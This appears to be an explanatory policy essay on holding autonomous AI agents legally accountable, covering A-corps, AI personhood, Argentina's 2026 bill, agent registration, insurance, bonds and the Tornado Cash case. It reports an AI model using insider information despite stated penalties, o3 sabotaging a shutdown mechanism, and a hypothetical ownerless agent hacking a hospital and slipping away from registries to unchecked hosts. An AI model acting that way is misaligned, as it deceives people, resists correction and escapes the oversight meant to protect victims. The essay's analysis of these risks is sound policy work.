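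### Which human, and which AI

Arbel and colleagues open with a story set in 2030. Claude offers to speed up your home internet and starts seventeen copies of itself. The copies consult a GPT model and work with Alexa, while some cheap Qwen agents get advice from an outside mapping service. Three months later, two FBI agents come to your door because your network has been connecting through a defense contractor's. The logs show a Claude agent that nobody claims, and the Qwen agents no longer exist.

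The FBI would first want to know which human is behind the break-in. Arbel and colleagues call this kind of identification "thin" identity. The A-corp provides it because investigators can trace a certificate to the registry and from there to an owner.

"Thick" identity means knowing which AI took an action. Arbel and colleagues think the law needs this too, because an owner often cannot foresee or supervise an agent's decisions. If a Walmart employee murdered several people, it would be strange to hold only Walmart liable, since the employee could have prevented the murders most easily.

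To punish the right AI, courts have to be able to tell where one agent ends and another begins. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a legal system that always blames Anna. If Betty doesn't care about her sister, punishing Anna will not change what Betty does. If the twins want one of them to succeed and don't mind which, Anna will confess to everything while Betty carries on. The law should treat twins with separate goals as two agents and twins with a shared goal as one. Telling these cases apart is much harder with software. Two copies of one model may work together, or compete because their users gave them different instructions.

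Arbel and colleagues do not try to settle which AI systems belong together. They argue that an A-corp would make the systems sort themselves.

### Would liability change what an agent does?

The argument has five steps.

1. AI agents pursue goals and change their plans when circumstances change.
2. Almost any goal takes resources, above all computing power.
3. If agents hold their resources through an A-corp, whichever AI has the key will share control only with AIs that want the same things. Others would spend the money on their own projects.
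4. An A-corp that shares control with the wrong AIs runs out of money and fails. The survivors consistently pursue one set of goals.
5. Damages take away resources that those goals require, so the AIs in charge will take care not to harm people.

Suppose one Claude is told to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul agent holds the key, it might let the Copenhagen agent research taxi prices but not buy plane tickets. The Copenhagen agent may accept this because it has no money of its own.

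There is some evidence that AI agents respond to penalties. Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation in which language models face changing legal incentives, though it is closer to a demonstration than a controlled test. In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, had GPT-4 play a stock trader under pressure and gave it an inside tip. They also varied the likelihood of discovery and punishment stated in the instructions. GPT-4 used the tip less often as the stated risk rose, but sometimes used it even when told that discovery was almost certain.

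Arbel and colleagues also cite 2025 tests by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more when told in their instructions that they were the only copy and would never run again. This suggests that some models act to avoid losing the ability to run. But all these models are old now, and neither experiment involved a court taking money that an agent needed.

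The Hugging Face attack is less encouraging for this argument because the agents were focused mainly on an automated grader. An agent whose only goal is to pass today's test loses nothing if its company pays damages next year. The argument applies much better to an agent with a long-term goal, such as one that trades to keep itself running.

Agents need computing power, but they can get it without an A-corp. Arbel and colleagues compare a model's stolen weights to DNA in a test tube, harmless until someone runs them, and expect an unregistered copy to have trouble buying computing power. That would be true if the copy had to rent from a law-abiding host, but it could instead hijack smart ovens or pay cryptocurrency to a host that doesn't check who its customers are.

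It is also unclear whether the AIs would sort themselves well. Arbel and colleagues concede that an AI may not know its own goals, let alone another's. They rely on failure to remove badly organized A-corps, but each failure may have victims. Failure removes A-corps that lose money, which are not always the ones that do harm, so an A-corp that hides its crimes well could survive.

The last step has a problem that economists also see with human defendants, who can't lose more than they have. Suppose that hijacking the hospital's machines would give the trading agent $200,000 worth of computing power, with a 5 percent chance that it would have to pay for the damage. If it could pay the full $10 million, the expected cost would be $500,000, and it would stay out. Because it has only $3 million, the expected cost is $150,000, and the break-in is worth the risk. If certificates made agents easier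 to trace and the chance rose to 7 percent, the expected cost would be $210,000, and the agent would stay out. So an A-corp could deter some harm even when it couldn't pay for all of it, provided that the agent foresaw the damage. An agent that expected to borrow idle machines without breaking anything would leave the $10 million out of its calculation.

### When the owner dies

Arbel and colleagues list death among the reasons holding humans liable is not enough. Yet they require every A-corp to have an identifiable human owner and give no rule for what happens when that owner dies.

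Ordinary inheritance law would presumably pass the A-corp to the heirs, but under this design the transfer has no effect until someone records it. If nobody does, the registry still lists the dead owner, and thin identity leads only to that person. The AI manager still has the key, so its certificates still verify, and banks and hosts have no reason to stop dealing with it.

After the owner's death, the victim could still sue the A-corp and collect its money. The agent might even have more reason to be careful. Arbel and colleagues concede that an agent has less reason to protect the A-corp's money if the owner could take it all out as dividends, which a dead owner can't do. But no human would be left to wind up the A-corp or notice that it had begun breaking into other people's networks. It would be very much like Bayern's company without members, although easier to identify.

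A legislature could fix much of this by making the certificate lapse unless a living owner renewed it every year. The agent would then lose access to law-abiding banks and hosts within a year or so of its owner's death.

### A bundle of obligations

Leibo and colleagues, who work mainly at Google DeepMind, start with a case the A-corp doesn't cover, an agent whose owner is dead or can't be identified. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society gives to something because doing so is useful, and they don't think there is a fact about what a person really is that could settle whether an AI is one.

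A society can also give an agent some of the rights and duties of a legal person without the others. The political economist Elinor Ostrom and her colleague Edella Schlager showed that property works this way, since someone may have the right to use land but not to sell it. An AI agent could likewise have a duty to pay damages and the power to make contracts without the right to vote. Leibo and colleagues call one such combination "sanctionability without suffrage".

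They contrast ships with New Zealand's Whanganui River. Treating a ship as a defendant makes it liable for what it does to others, while the river's status is mostly about what people owe the river. They imagine an AI trained on a grandmother's diaries and messages that advises her family for decades, until her great-grandchildren feel a duty to look after it. That AI might need a status like the river's, while an ownerless trading agent needs only the ship's. After a judgment against the trading agent, a court could seize its working capital or order the "arrest" of its software.

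The agent would need a stable address, which an official register or cryptography could provide. Leibo and colleagues want this arrangement to keep working when no responsible human exists. In principle, a court could therefore treat an agent as a person even if nobody had registered it, as a court can arrest a ship whose owner is unknown. This differs from an A-corp, which exists only if somebody sets one up.

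However, a legislature could let victims sue an agent's wallet without making the agent a legal person. Personhood would add a duty that the agent could breach, which neither vicarious liability nor the old ship cases provide. A court could then find that the agent had wronged the hospital without first finding that a human was careless. This is an advantage, but it would not help the hospital collect the money.

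### The case against

Many lawyers worry that owners would use AI persons to avoid paying for harm. Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, accepted in a 2020 article that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but found the arguments for doing so too weak. He warned that people would have a reason to protect themselves by shifting risks onto the new persons. Desai and Riedl's example of Air Canada shows how this might happen. The airline lost its case after blaming its chatbot, but it would have had a much better argument if the chatbot had been a legal person.

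Arbel and colleagues can reply that an A-corp's owner is on a public register and that ordinary companies already limit their owners' liability. Both points are true, but they mean a victim may be no better off suing an A-corp than suing an ordinary company with little money. Arbel and colleagues set no minimum amount that an A-corp must hold.

Gervais and Nay's alternative is to attribute an AI's acts to the humans behind it. This works for nearly all of today's agents, but not for the founder's agent two years after her death. A legislature could respond to both concerns by granting legal personhood only when a court finds that no human owns or controls the agent. Under that rule, OpenAI could not have used the agent's personhood to avoid responsibility for the Hugging Face attack.

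Rajagopalan's objection is harder to answer. A statute declaring AI agents to be persons would not supply a representative, any assets or a way to stop them. The hospital could sue the agent, but nobody would be there to respond on its behalf, and it might have no money to pay damages. The A-corp partly meets this objection, since it can own money and has a certificate that the state could presumably revoke. But revoking the certificate wouldn't turn off the computer running the AI, and once the owner is dead, the AI is the A-corp's only representative. A human trustee or director therefore helps a victim more than legal personhood alone.

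### Argentina's non-human corporation

The Argentine president, Javier Milei, has become the best-known advocate of companies run by AI. In May 2026 his government sent Congress a bill to replace the 1972 companies law. On June 4 Milei and his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, described a "non-human corporation" in the *Financial Times*. AI agents or robots would operate it, and human shareholders would be optional, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*.

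The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that an AI may behave recklessly because it cannot go to prison. Milei had compared his plan to the Dutch East India Company, and Harari pointed out that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and later ruled the region. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop, as The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reports.

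In *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026), an official statement from the Presidencia de la Nación, Milei replied that if AI companies are riskier than human ones, it matters more that victims can identify assets to claim against. He would rather have a claim on a company's net worth than no protection at all. On punishment, Harari had said that an AI would do everything it could to avoid bankruptcy, which would be like death for it. Milei uses this point against him, arguing that an AI has more to lose than a human executive, "death rather than prison", and will probably be more cautious.

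Milei's point about assets is good if the company has assets. His point about bankruptcy is weaker, because a company near bankruptcy has little left to lose, which can give it a reason to gamble or cheat, and because an agent that has copied itself elsewhere can outlive its company.

The bill is much less radical than its publicity suggests. Its most autonomous type of company, modeled on a DAO, needs a human legal representative and, where anti-money-laundering rules apply, a human compliance officer. In the May draft, the administrators must also be human, and the company pays from its own assets for damage its software causes. The human promoter who sets up the company has unlimited liability for its obligations at formation, but that liability ends once the company is properly registered. Someone harmed two years later would have no claim against the promoter on that basis.

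Daniel Vítolo, a former head of Argentina's companies regulator, said that press coverage had overstated what the bill does and that AI is not yet a legal person in the country. He wants to give AI legal personhood so that the state can regulate it, according to Perfil's *Ex titular de la Inspección General de Justicia* (2026).

Ybarra (2026) reports in *Senado* that a Senate committee took the bill up again on August 11. After further criticism, the government decided to change the bill, mainly the part on automated companies, according to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026), so the human safeguards in the May draft may not be final. The bill had not become law by September 27, when ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) reported experts' warnings that Argentina could become a laboratory for impunity. That report says the bill would give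 AI legal personality, but under the May draft the legal person is a company with human administrators.

### Laws against AI personhood

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. The Commission never proposed such a law, and in October 2020 the Parliament took the position that AI systems have no legal personality.

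Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI by statute: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws also cover animals and natural features, so they would rule out a status like the Whanganui River's.

These bans probably would not stop an A-corp, because they deny personhood to the AI, and the legal person in an A-corp is the company. Utah's DAO law even took effect in the same year as its ban. A 2025 Ohio bill goes further and would also prevent AI systems from owning property or serving as company managers. None of these bans would give a hospital anyone to sue if the agent's owner had died.

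### If the founder had registered an A-corp

Suppose A-corps were compulsory. The founder registers one, puts the $3 million in its name and gives the agent the key. The host checks the certificate before renting out the server. The founder then dies, nobody records a new owner, and two years later the agent attacks the hospital.

An agent would be unlikely to sign a break-in with its certificate, and according to Arbel and colleagues, an A-corp that has not used its certificate has legally "done nothing". They clearly still mean A-corps to be liable for unsigned wrongs, since they expect A-corps to pay damages, but a statute would have to say how a court should attribute such wrongs. For instance, it could treat whatever an agent does from a server that an A-corp rents as the A-corp's own act.

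With that rule, the hospital could trace the attack to the server, get the A-corp's number from the host and sue. It could already have found the founder's dissolved company through the host's records. The main improvement over suing that company is that the hospital would not have to show that the founder was careless when she launched the agent.

The hospital would still recover at most $3 million, and only the stablecoin would be easy to freeze. The state could revoke the A-corp's certificate, and law-abiding hosts and exchanges would then refuse to deal with the agent. But the agent could still move its ether, because a transfer on the Ethereum network requires only the private key to the address, not a listing in a registry of A-corps. If the agent sent the $1 million in ether to a new address without using its certificate, the A-corp might still legally own the money, but that wouldn't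 help the hospital collect it.

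## Registration, insurance and the power to suspend

The founder could have arranged a trustee, a second keyholder and a reserve of money before she died, but no law required her to. Rajagopalan thinks the law should require such arrangements while someone is still there to make them. An agent has to rent computing power, make payments and sell its services. If the companies it relies on to do this had to refuse any agent without an accountable person on record, a deployer would have to name someone before launching one. Those companies would also gradually stop serving an agent that later lost its owner.

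### Six layers from transport law

Rajagopalan draws each of the six layers of her proposal from existing rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and motor carriers (trucking and bus companies), according to the abstract on Marginal Revolution. Such vehicles can do great damage far from their owners, who sometimes die or go bankrupt.

1. **Registration** puts an owner on record before the activity starts. In the United States, nobody may normally fly an unregistered aircraft, and a registration ends 30 days after the death of the person who holds it. The same rule for AI agents would miss the founder, whose agent belonged to a company, unless companies also had to name a living human.
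2. **Identification** connects what an outsider sees with an entry on the register. Most drones in the US must broadcast a serial number by radio. A bystander can pick up the number, but only the aviation authority and authorized agencies can match it to an owner. An agent could attach a number to its messages in the same way.
3. **Verification** means that someone checks. Port inspectors examine the certificates of foreign ships, and a warship may board a vessel on the high seas if it has good reason to suspect that no country has registered it. Rajagopalan, quoted by Cowen and Pearson, would treat an agent that can't show a registration as a "stateless vessel, presumptively unlawful", which every law-abiding provider may refuse.
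4. **Financial responsibility** means proof that someone can pay. A trucking company that carries ordinary freight between states generally needs $750,000 of liability cover, and up to $5 million for the most dangerous cargoes. The insurer must pay injured members of the public even if the policy doesn't list the truck that hit them, and can then reclaim the money from the company. Victims of AI agents would need a similar promise, or an insurer might argue that the policy covered trading but not hacking.
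5. **Lifecycle traceability** keeps the record attached as things change. A large ship has one identification number from construction to the scrapyard, whatever its name, flag or owner. An agent's record would also have to cover changes of model and any copies, a problem that shipping registers have never had.
6. **Suspension** is the power to stop the activity. In October 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a General Motors company, three weeks after one of its cars hit and dragged a pedestrian. The cars stopped because Cruise obeyed. With an ownerless agent, the order would have to go to the host, the exchange and the stablecoin's issuer.

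Trucks are easier to regulate than AI agents because they have to use roads, where the police can see them, and nobody can make a thousand copies of one overnight.

### A credential that expires

*Law at the Speed of AI* describes an architecture called "Autonomy Under Law" that would build several of these layers into software. A person or company registers the agent and signs a mandate, written in both ordinary language and code, that states what the agent may do. A component attached to the agent compares each proposed act with the mandate, then allows it, denies it, or refers it to a named human or a central system. When the agent deals with another organization, it presents a credential showing whose authority it has, and that organization checks the credential against the register.

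Under the proposal, the register does not accept an agent whose ownership is unclear. An agent later cut off from its principal (the person or company it acts for) loses its authority when its credential expires or when it has failed to "call home" for too long. Banks, hosts and other participants then refuse to deal with it. Revoking an agent's credential also cancels those of any agents it created. An unregistered copy has no valid credential.

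This proposal deals more directly than any other with an agent whose owner has died. But calling home shows only that the agent can reach a computer, which may keep responding long after the founder's death. A living person should therefore have to renew the credential, as with an A-corp's certificate. The proposal also lists a change in legal status as a ground for revocation, which would cover the dissolution of the founder's company if the two registers shared data.

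A refusal at the boundary protects those who deal with the agent, but not a hospital that it hacks. *Law at the Speed of AI* accepts that ordinary law must still deal with harm to outsiders, and that its claims to prevent certain failures are claims about a design. A simulation is comparing the harm that agents do with and without the system, but the results are not out yet. The system would benefit a victim like the hospital only indirectly, because an agent that could no longer pay its host might have stopped running before the attack.

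Much of the proposal responds to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government that the proposal calls the Multi-Agent Systems Report. The report sorts deployments by whether they are governed by one organization, several organizations that have agreed on rules, or nobody. It finds that no one on the open internet has the standing to issue identities to every agent. A commercial platform can issue them to its own agents but has no reason to issue them to anyone else's, and an agent on a private machine has no issuer. As a result, an agent that cheats one customer can use a new name with the next.

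Numbering agents is also of little use if one person can collect thousands of numbers. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents per person. Reid and colleagues, who mention this case, suggest tying every agent to a verified human, so that 88 favorable reviews from the same person's agents would count as one.

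### What exists so far

The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, launched the Agent Name Service project on November 10, 2026, according to Lopez. The service is modeled on the Domain Name System, which matches web addresses to servers, and is meant to help people trace an agent to whoever launched it. Like an A-corp registry, it would be much less useful once that person had died.

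In August 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the Johns Hopkins professor Gillian Hadfield held a workshop for 25 people from universities, AI labs, regulators and industry. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe the identification system the participants designed. Each agent gets a number that works like a license plate. The other party to a deal sees the number, and an independent registry records who is behind the agent. The registry can also hold a profile listing the agent's underlying models, the tests those models have undergone, what the agent may do and who authorized it. A shop selling a $10 item might check none of this, while a bank might demand the name of the person behind the agent. A neutral third party could keep the most sensitive data and release it only through legal process.

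The workshop's system needs no new law, because companies could begin with existing technical standards. That makes it much easier to start, but it also means an ownerless agent could deal with companies that don't check.

In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach proposes a registration framework modeled on company registers and the numbering of securities. *Law at the Speed of AI* summarizes the framework's three levels. Basic registration gives an agent an identifier. Standard registration adds its deployer, function, permissions and degree of autonomy, and gives the deployer some legal protection in return. Full registration also requires a bond and a procedure for settling disputes. Only full registration would set money aside for victims, and a deployer who expects its agent to cause harm is the least likely to choose it.

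### The judgment-proof problem

An A-corp with only $3 million can find it worthwhile to risk $10 million of damage, because it can't lose more than it has. In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell showed that people who can't fully pay for the harm they cause have the same weak incentive to be careful. Cowen and Pearson compare this to telling a ten-year-old that a mistake will cost $10 million, which might have no more effect than saying $10,000.

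Suppose that while the founder is alive, her agent has a 10 percent chance of doing $10 million of damage in the coming year. She could remove the risk by spending $500,000 of the company's money on human supervision and tighter limits on the agent's internet access. The expected harm is 10 percent of $10 million, or $1 million, so the precaution is worth twice what it costs. But the company has only $3 million to lose, so its expected loss is $300,000, which is less than the precaution would cost. The company would need at least $5 million at stake to recover the cost of the precaution.

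If she thinks a court could reach only the $2 million in stablecoin, the expected loss falls to $200,000. A stricter liability rule would not help much, since the company can't lose more than it has.

Shavell also concluded that people in this position take on too many risky activities, because others bear part of the cost, and have little reason to insure themselves. At a fair price, full cover for the trading agent would cost the founder at least $1 million and save her an expected loss of $300,000. She would sensibly decline it, which is the best argument for making insurance compulsory.

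### Insurance, bonds, stakes and funds

Compulsory insurance works well here if the insurer can check whether the founder has paid for supervision. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, her premium would then fall from about $1 million to almost nothing if she spent $500,000 on it. If the insurer couldn't check, the premium would be the same either way and she would have no reason to pay for supervision. Insurers often address this with a deductible, the part of a loss that the customer pays. The deductible would have to be at least $5 million, which the company couldn't pay because it has only $3 million.

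Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring emerging risks from AI*, recommend compulsory insurance for some uses of AI and strict liability for some harms. Three of the seven authors worked for a Japanese insurance group that might benefit from selling the policies, but Shavell's arithmetic supports their recommendations. Weil and colleagues also point out that many agents may depend on a few companies' models, so a single flaw could cause many claims at once. The worst losses could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, more than insurers may be able to cover. To address these losses, they would expand punitive damages, so that in smaller cases developers would pay more than the harm done.

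Cowen and Pearson add that insurers set premiums largely from past losses. An agent that can abandon its identity after a claim can present itself as a new customer with a clean record.

A bond is money that someone commits in advance. If the founder's company deposited its own $3 million with a court or regulator, the hospital could collect all of it without a private key, but the agent would have no money left to trade or pay its rent. A surety company could instead promise to pay and then recover the money from the founder's company. The surety would want to know who it was dealing with, which is useful, and it would probably turn down an agent that nobody supervised.

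A stake is a bond held in a smart contract, which can confiscate the deposit when a specified event occurs. This suits events that a blockchain records, such as a missed payment. The contract couldn't detect on its own that a hospital had been hacked, so a court or arbitrator would need the power to release the money. A stake in ether could also lose half its value just before the victim needed it. *The Agent Economy* proposes letting agents without assets stake their reputation, measured by a score based on past work. Losing the score might well deter an agent that depends on customers, but it wouldn't compensate the hospital.

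An industry fund collects a levy from registered agents and pays victims when the responsible agent is uninsured or nobody can identify it. It is the only one of these remedies that pays for harm done by agents outside the system, but it does nothing to make those agents more careful.

The table shows the founder's position before the attack and the hospital's after it, assuming that a court finds the company liable.

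| Arrangement | What the company saves, on average, by taking the $500,000 precaution | What the hospital could collect |
|---|---|---|
| None, with only the stablecoin within reach | $200,000 | $2 million |
| A bond of the whole $3 million | $300,000 | $3 million |
| $10 million of insurance, with a lower premium for safe agents | $1 million | $10 million |
| $10 million of insurance at a flat premium | Nothing | $10 million |
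| An industry fund alone | $200,000 | $2 million, plus whatever the fund allows |

Only insurance that rewards the precaution makes it worth buying. The hospital, of course, would be happy with either kind of policy.

### Oil wells and uninsured drivers

Oil companies in the US must plug their wells when production ends, and they post bonds in case they disappear first. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that bonds for wells on federal land averaged $2,122 per well in 2018. Plugging a well and restoring the site cost about $20,000 in cheap cases and $145,000 in expensive ones, so the average bond would have covered about 11 percent of a cheap job or 1.5 percent of an expensive one.

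The government had set the minimum bonds in 1951 and 1960 and had not raised them since. A company could also cover all its wells on federal land nationwide with one $150,000 bond, or $150 per well for a company with 1,000 wells. Taxpayers have paid for much of the shortfall. In 2021 Congress set aside $4.7 billion to deal with abandoned, or "orphaned," wells. In 2024 the Interior Department raised the minimum bond for a single lease from $10,000 to $150,000.

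A regulator for AI agents could easily repeat these mistakes. A bond that looked adequate in 2026 might be far too small for the agents of 2030. If one bond covered an agent and all its copies, the founder's $3 million would come to only $3,000 per copy once there were a thousand copies. A sensible rule would require a yearly review of the amount and more money for each copy.

Car insurance has a better record, but the Insurance Research Council, an American industry body, estimated that 15.4 percent of US drivers were uninsured in 2023, even though nearly every state requires cover. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau has estimated that about 300,000 uninsured vehicles are on the road on a typical day, out of some 40 million. The first figure counts drivers and the second counts vehicles, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Still, British police can automatically check license plates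 against a national insurance database and seize uninsured cars. This supports Rajagopalan's emphasis on verification, since a duty to insure works better when someone checks compliance.

The British bureau also compensates the victims of uninsured and hit-and-run drivers, using a levy on insurers that lawful drivers ultimately pay. When nobody can identify the car, it generally pays for damaged property only if someone was also seriously hurt. Without that condition, drivers could invent another car to claim for damage they caused themselves. New York's fund for such accidents pays at most $25,000 for one person's injuries, or $50,000 for a death, and nothing for property. A fund for AI victims that copied either model would help an injured patient a little, but would probably pay the hospital nothing for its $10 million of repairs and cancelled treatment.

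### Agents that stay outside

The most obvious objection is that a dangerous agent won't register. Cowen and Pearson concede that checks would mostly catch "the agent that was mostly law-abiding to begin with". An agent could use stolen credentials or pay a poor person to register for it.

Some hosts would not ask for credentials at all. *The Agent Economy* describes networks in which people offer their graphics processors on a blockchain and agents bid for processing time with funds from their own wallets. The agents would also issue their own identities. The aim is for an agent to support itself without a human sponsor, which is what compulsory registration is supposed to prevent.

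If AI agents are hosted abroad, countries that want fees could register them without asking much about them, a problem familiar from shipping. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than two-fifths of the world's merchant fleet by carrying capacity, although most of the owners live elsewhere. Ports deal with this by inspecting foreign ships themselves. An American exchange could likewise inspect agents and refuse those from careless registries, but some agents might get around the checks, as some tankers do by flying false flags.

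Refusing to serve unregistered agents can still make it harder for them to stay unregistered. Cowen and Pearson argue that chips and electricity come from humans who want ordinary money, so even an agent with its own currency must deal with the regulated economy at some point. They would start by requiring credentials for computing power, and might make businesses that serve unregistered agents liable for the harm those agents do. Their argument is plausible for an agent that needs a data center, but much weaker for a small model on a hijacked TV box, whose owner already pays for the electricity.

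Hadfield and colleagues warn that strict limits on payments could push agents towards cryptocurrency. They suggest that developers train models to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human has approved it. That might stop an ordinary agent from starting to use it on its own, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can train the refusal away.

### The burden on everyone else

These checks would burden lawful users, most of whose agents will never hurt anyone. Hadfield and colleagues worry that a central register could reveal what people use their agents for, and that people might constantly have to prove that they are not agents. Each check should be quick. Arbel and colleagues expect verifying an A-corp's credential to take 100 to 300 milliseconds. The paperwork could be a bigger burden, especially for students and small firms that can't afford a compliance department.

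Financial requirements would also keep some people out. A developer who had to get $10 million of insurance for an agent that books restaurants would probably give up or move abroad. Cowen and Pearson compare this to making banks hold capital worth 80 percent of their business, which would send much of their lending to less regulated firms.

A reasonable compromise could follow US drone rules. People who fly for fun don't have to register drones under 250 grams, and registering heavier ones costs $5 for three years. A similar rule could exempt agents that spend small sums under a user's daily supervision. An agent that holds millions of dollars, rents its own servers and can run for months without a human would need the full set of checks. The threshold should apply to all of a deployer's agents combined, so that no one can avoid the checks by splitting a large agent into a hundred small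 ones.

### If registration had been compulsory

Suppose the founder must register the agent, buy $10 million of insurance, and name a living human who will renew the registration every year. She names herself. The host, the exchange and the stablecoin's issuer must check the register.

If the agent attacks the hospital six months after her death, the registration and the policy may both still be in force. The hospital gets the agent's number from the host and uses it to find the company and its insurer in the registry. The hospital still has to show that the company is liable, unless the law makes liability strict. If it succeeds, it could recover its whole $10 million, which it could not do through a trust or legal personhood.

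In the original example, the attack comes two years after her death. By then, at least one renewal date has passed and nobody has renewed. The insurer has stopped receiving premiums or signed forms, so it has warned the registry that the policy is ending, as truck insurers must warn the federal government. The registry suspends the agent and the host disconnects the server, which probably prevents the attack. The host preserves the server's contents so that the heirs or a receiver can look for the private key.

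The agent might escape before then, since it could read the renewal notices and has $1 million in ether to spend on a host that doesn't check. To reduce this risk, the host should disconnect the server before anyone tells the agent that its registration is about to end. If the agent escaped anyway and attacked the hospital from elsewhere, the policy would have lapsed, so the hospital would have to claim from the industry fund. A levy of $20 a year on a million registered agents would raise $20 million a year, enough to pay for two such attacks if the fund covered a hospital's financial losses and had no cap like New York's.

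## Whether code that no one controls can be sanctioned

A register of AI agents would list the agents that hosts and exchanges should refuse. The US Treasury already keeps a similar list of foreign people and organizations that Americans may not deal with. In August 2022 its Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) added Tornado Cash, a crypto service that runs on smart contracts. Six users sued, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court held that OFAC had no power to block code that nobody can own. The case did not involve AI, but a judge may see an ownerless agent as similar to such code.

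### How Tornado Cash hides a payment

Anyone can read the Ethereum ledger, so if someone pays a shop from the address that holds their savings, the shop can look up the balance. Tornado Cash breaks the link between two addresses by mixing many people's deposits. Judge Don Willett's opinion for the appeals court in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) gives the example of a user who sends 100 ether to a smart contract, called a pool, that accepts only deposits of that size. The user gets a secret key, in effect a password, and later enters it to have the pool send 100 ether to a different address. Because all the deposits are the same size, the amounts don't reveal which deposit belongs to which withdrawal. Matching them gets harder as more people use the pool, though a pool with only one user hides nothing.

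Withdrawing is awkward because every Ethereum transaction costs a fee in ether. A new, empty address can't pay the fee, and sending it ether from an old address would reveal the connection. Third parties called relayers solve this by paying the fee and keeping a share of the withdrawal. To join the official list of relayers, they must commit some TORN, a token created by Tornado Cash's developers. A separate smart contract charges relayers for most of these withdrawals and passes the money to TORN holders who have locked up their tokens to vote in the Tornado Cash DAO. Relayers are optional, but according to the Treasury's evidence, 84 percent of transactions used one.

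The developers launched the service in 2019 and at first could change the pools' code. In 2020 they gave up that power in a "trusted setup ceremony" with more than 1,100 participants, which made at least twenty contracts, including the pools, permanently immutable. The DAO, which the developers announced afterwards, can vote on new projects and some optional features but can't change the pools. The contracts that list the relayers and count the votes could still be changed.

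### What the Treasury forbade

OFAC said that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through Tornado Cash since 2019, including $455 million that North Korean hackers had allegedly stolen, according to WorldECR (2025). OFAC first listed the website, 37 smart contracts and a donation address. In November 2022 it replaced this listing with one that covered 53 Ethereum addresses and also relied on an order against North Korea. It described Tornado Cash as an entity made up of its founders, other developers and the DAO.

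*A Whirlwind of Change* (Greenbacker, Hutchison and colleagues, 2025) explains that Americans could no longer send money, goods or services to Tornado Cash or receive any from it, which in practice meant they couldn't use it. They could still read and teach the code, and anyone with ether stuck in a pool could ask OFAC for a license to withdraw it. Some of the people affected had good reasons for wanting privacy. Tyler Almeida, one of the six plaintiffs, had used Tornado Cash to donate to the Ukrainian war effort because he feared Russian hackers would trace the donation to him.

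The pools kept running throughout, and North Korean hackers could keep using them. Because nobody can refuse an incoming transfer on Ethereum, a stranger could put an American at legal risk by sending them ether from a pool.

OFAC's main authority was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. Once the president has declared an emergency over a foreign threat, the act lets the government block "any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". To block something, the government therefore has to show that it is property and that a foreign country, person or entity has an interest in it.

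### A vending machine with no owner

The Treasury initially won *Van Loon v. Department of Treasury* in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas in 2023. Judge Robert Pitman held that Tornado Cash was an association, using a dictionary definition of the term as a body of people who have combined for a common purpose. Its founders and developers wrote the code, and the DAO governed the platform. Together they had advertised jobs and kept a fund to pay contributors. The plaintiffs objected that many TORN holders had never agreed to any common purpose. Pitman compared those holders to shareholders who don't vote, since a corporation still exists without their participation.

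OFAC's regulations say that property includes "contracts of any nature whatsoever", and Pitman held that smart contracts qualify. He classed them as unilateral contracts, in which one side makes an open offer and the other accepts by doing something, as when someone offers a reward for a lost dog and a neighbor brings it back. The plaintiffs had compared smart contracts to vending machines to show that they run without human help. Pitman used the comparison against them, because a vending machine is also an open offer to anyone with a coin, and selling a drink through one is a contract even though no person takes part in the sale.

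Pitman found a property interest because the DAO received a steady income in TORN from withdrawals that used relayers. The plaintiffs argued that a power company profits from a heat wave without owning the weather. Pitman answered that the company does own its equipment, and he thought the smart contracts were more like the equipment.

Pitman deferred heavily to OFAC on all these points. The precedents he applied require courts to accept an agency's reading of its own national security regulations unless that reading is plainly inconsistent with them.

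### The ownership test

While the appeal was pending, the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). It overruled *Chevron*, a forty-year-old precedent under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges must now work out the best reading for themselves. In November 2024, three judges of the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, interpreted the word "property" for themselves and reversed Pitman's ruling in an opinion by Judge Willett.

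1. IEEPA does not define property, so the word has its ordinary meaning. Dictionaries from around 1977 define it as something a person can own.
2. Ownership includes the right to exclude other people. An owner doesn't need total control but must have some.
3. Nobody can stop anyone else from using the pools, and since 2020 nobody has been able to change or remove them.
4. The pools are therefore "not capable of being owned". They are not property, and OFAC can't block them.

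The Treasury also relied on OFAC's own, longer definition of property. Willett replied that everything the definition lists, from bank deposits to patents, is something people can own, so it doesn't cover code that no one can own. The Treasury argued that Tornado Cash earned money from the pools much as an inventor does from a patent. But the fees came through the changeable contract that lists the relayers, and the Treasury had not shown that any foreigner had locked up TORN to receive them.

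Willett then rejected the idea that the pools are contracts. A contract needs at least two parties, and a person who deposits ether in an immutable pool deals only with software. The owner of a vending machine can restock, unplug or destroy it, but the developers of Tornado Cash cannot shut down a pool. Willett wrote that if the developers had ever made an offer to the public, they withdrew it when they gave up control.

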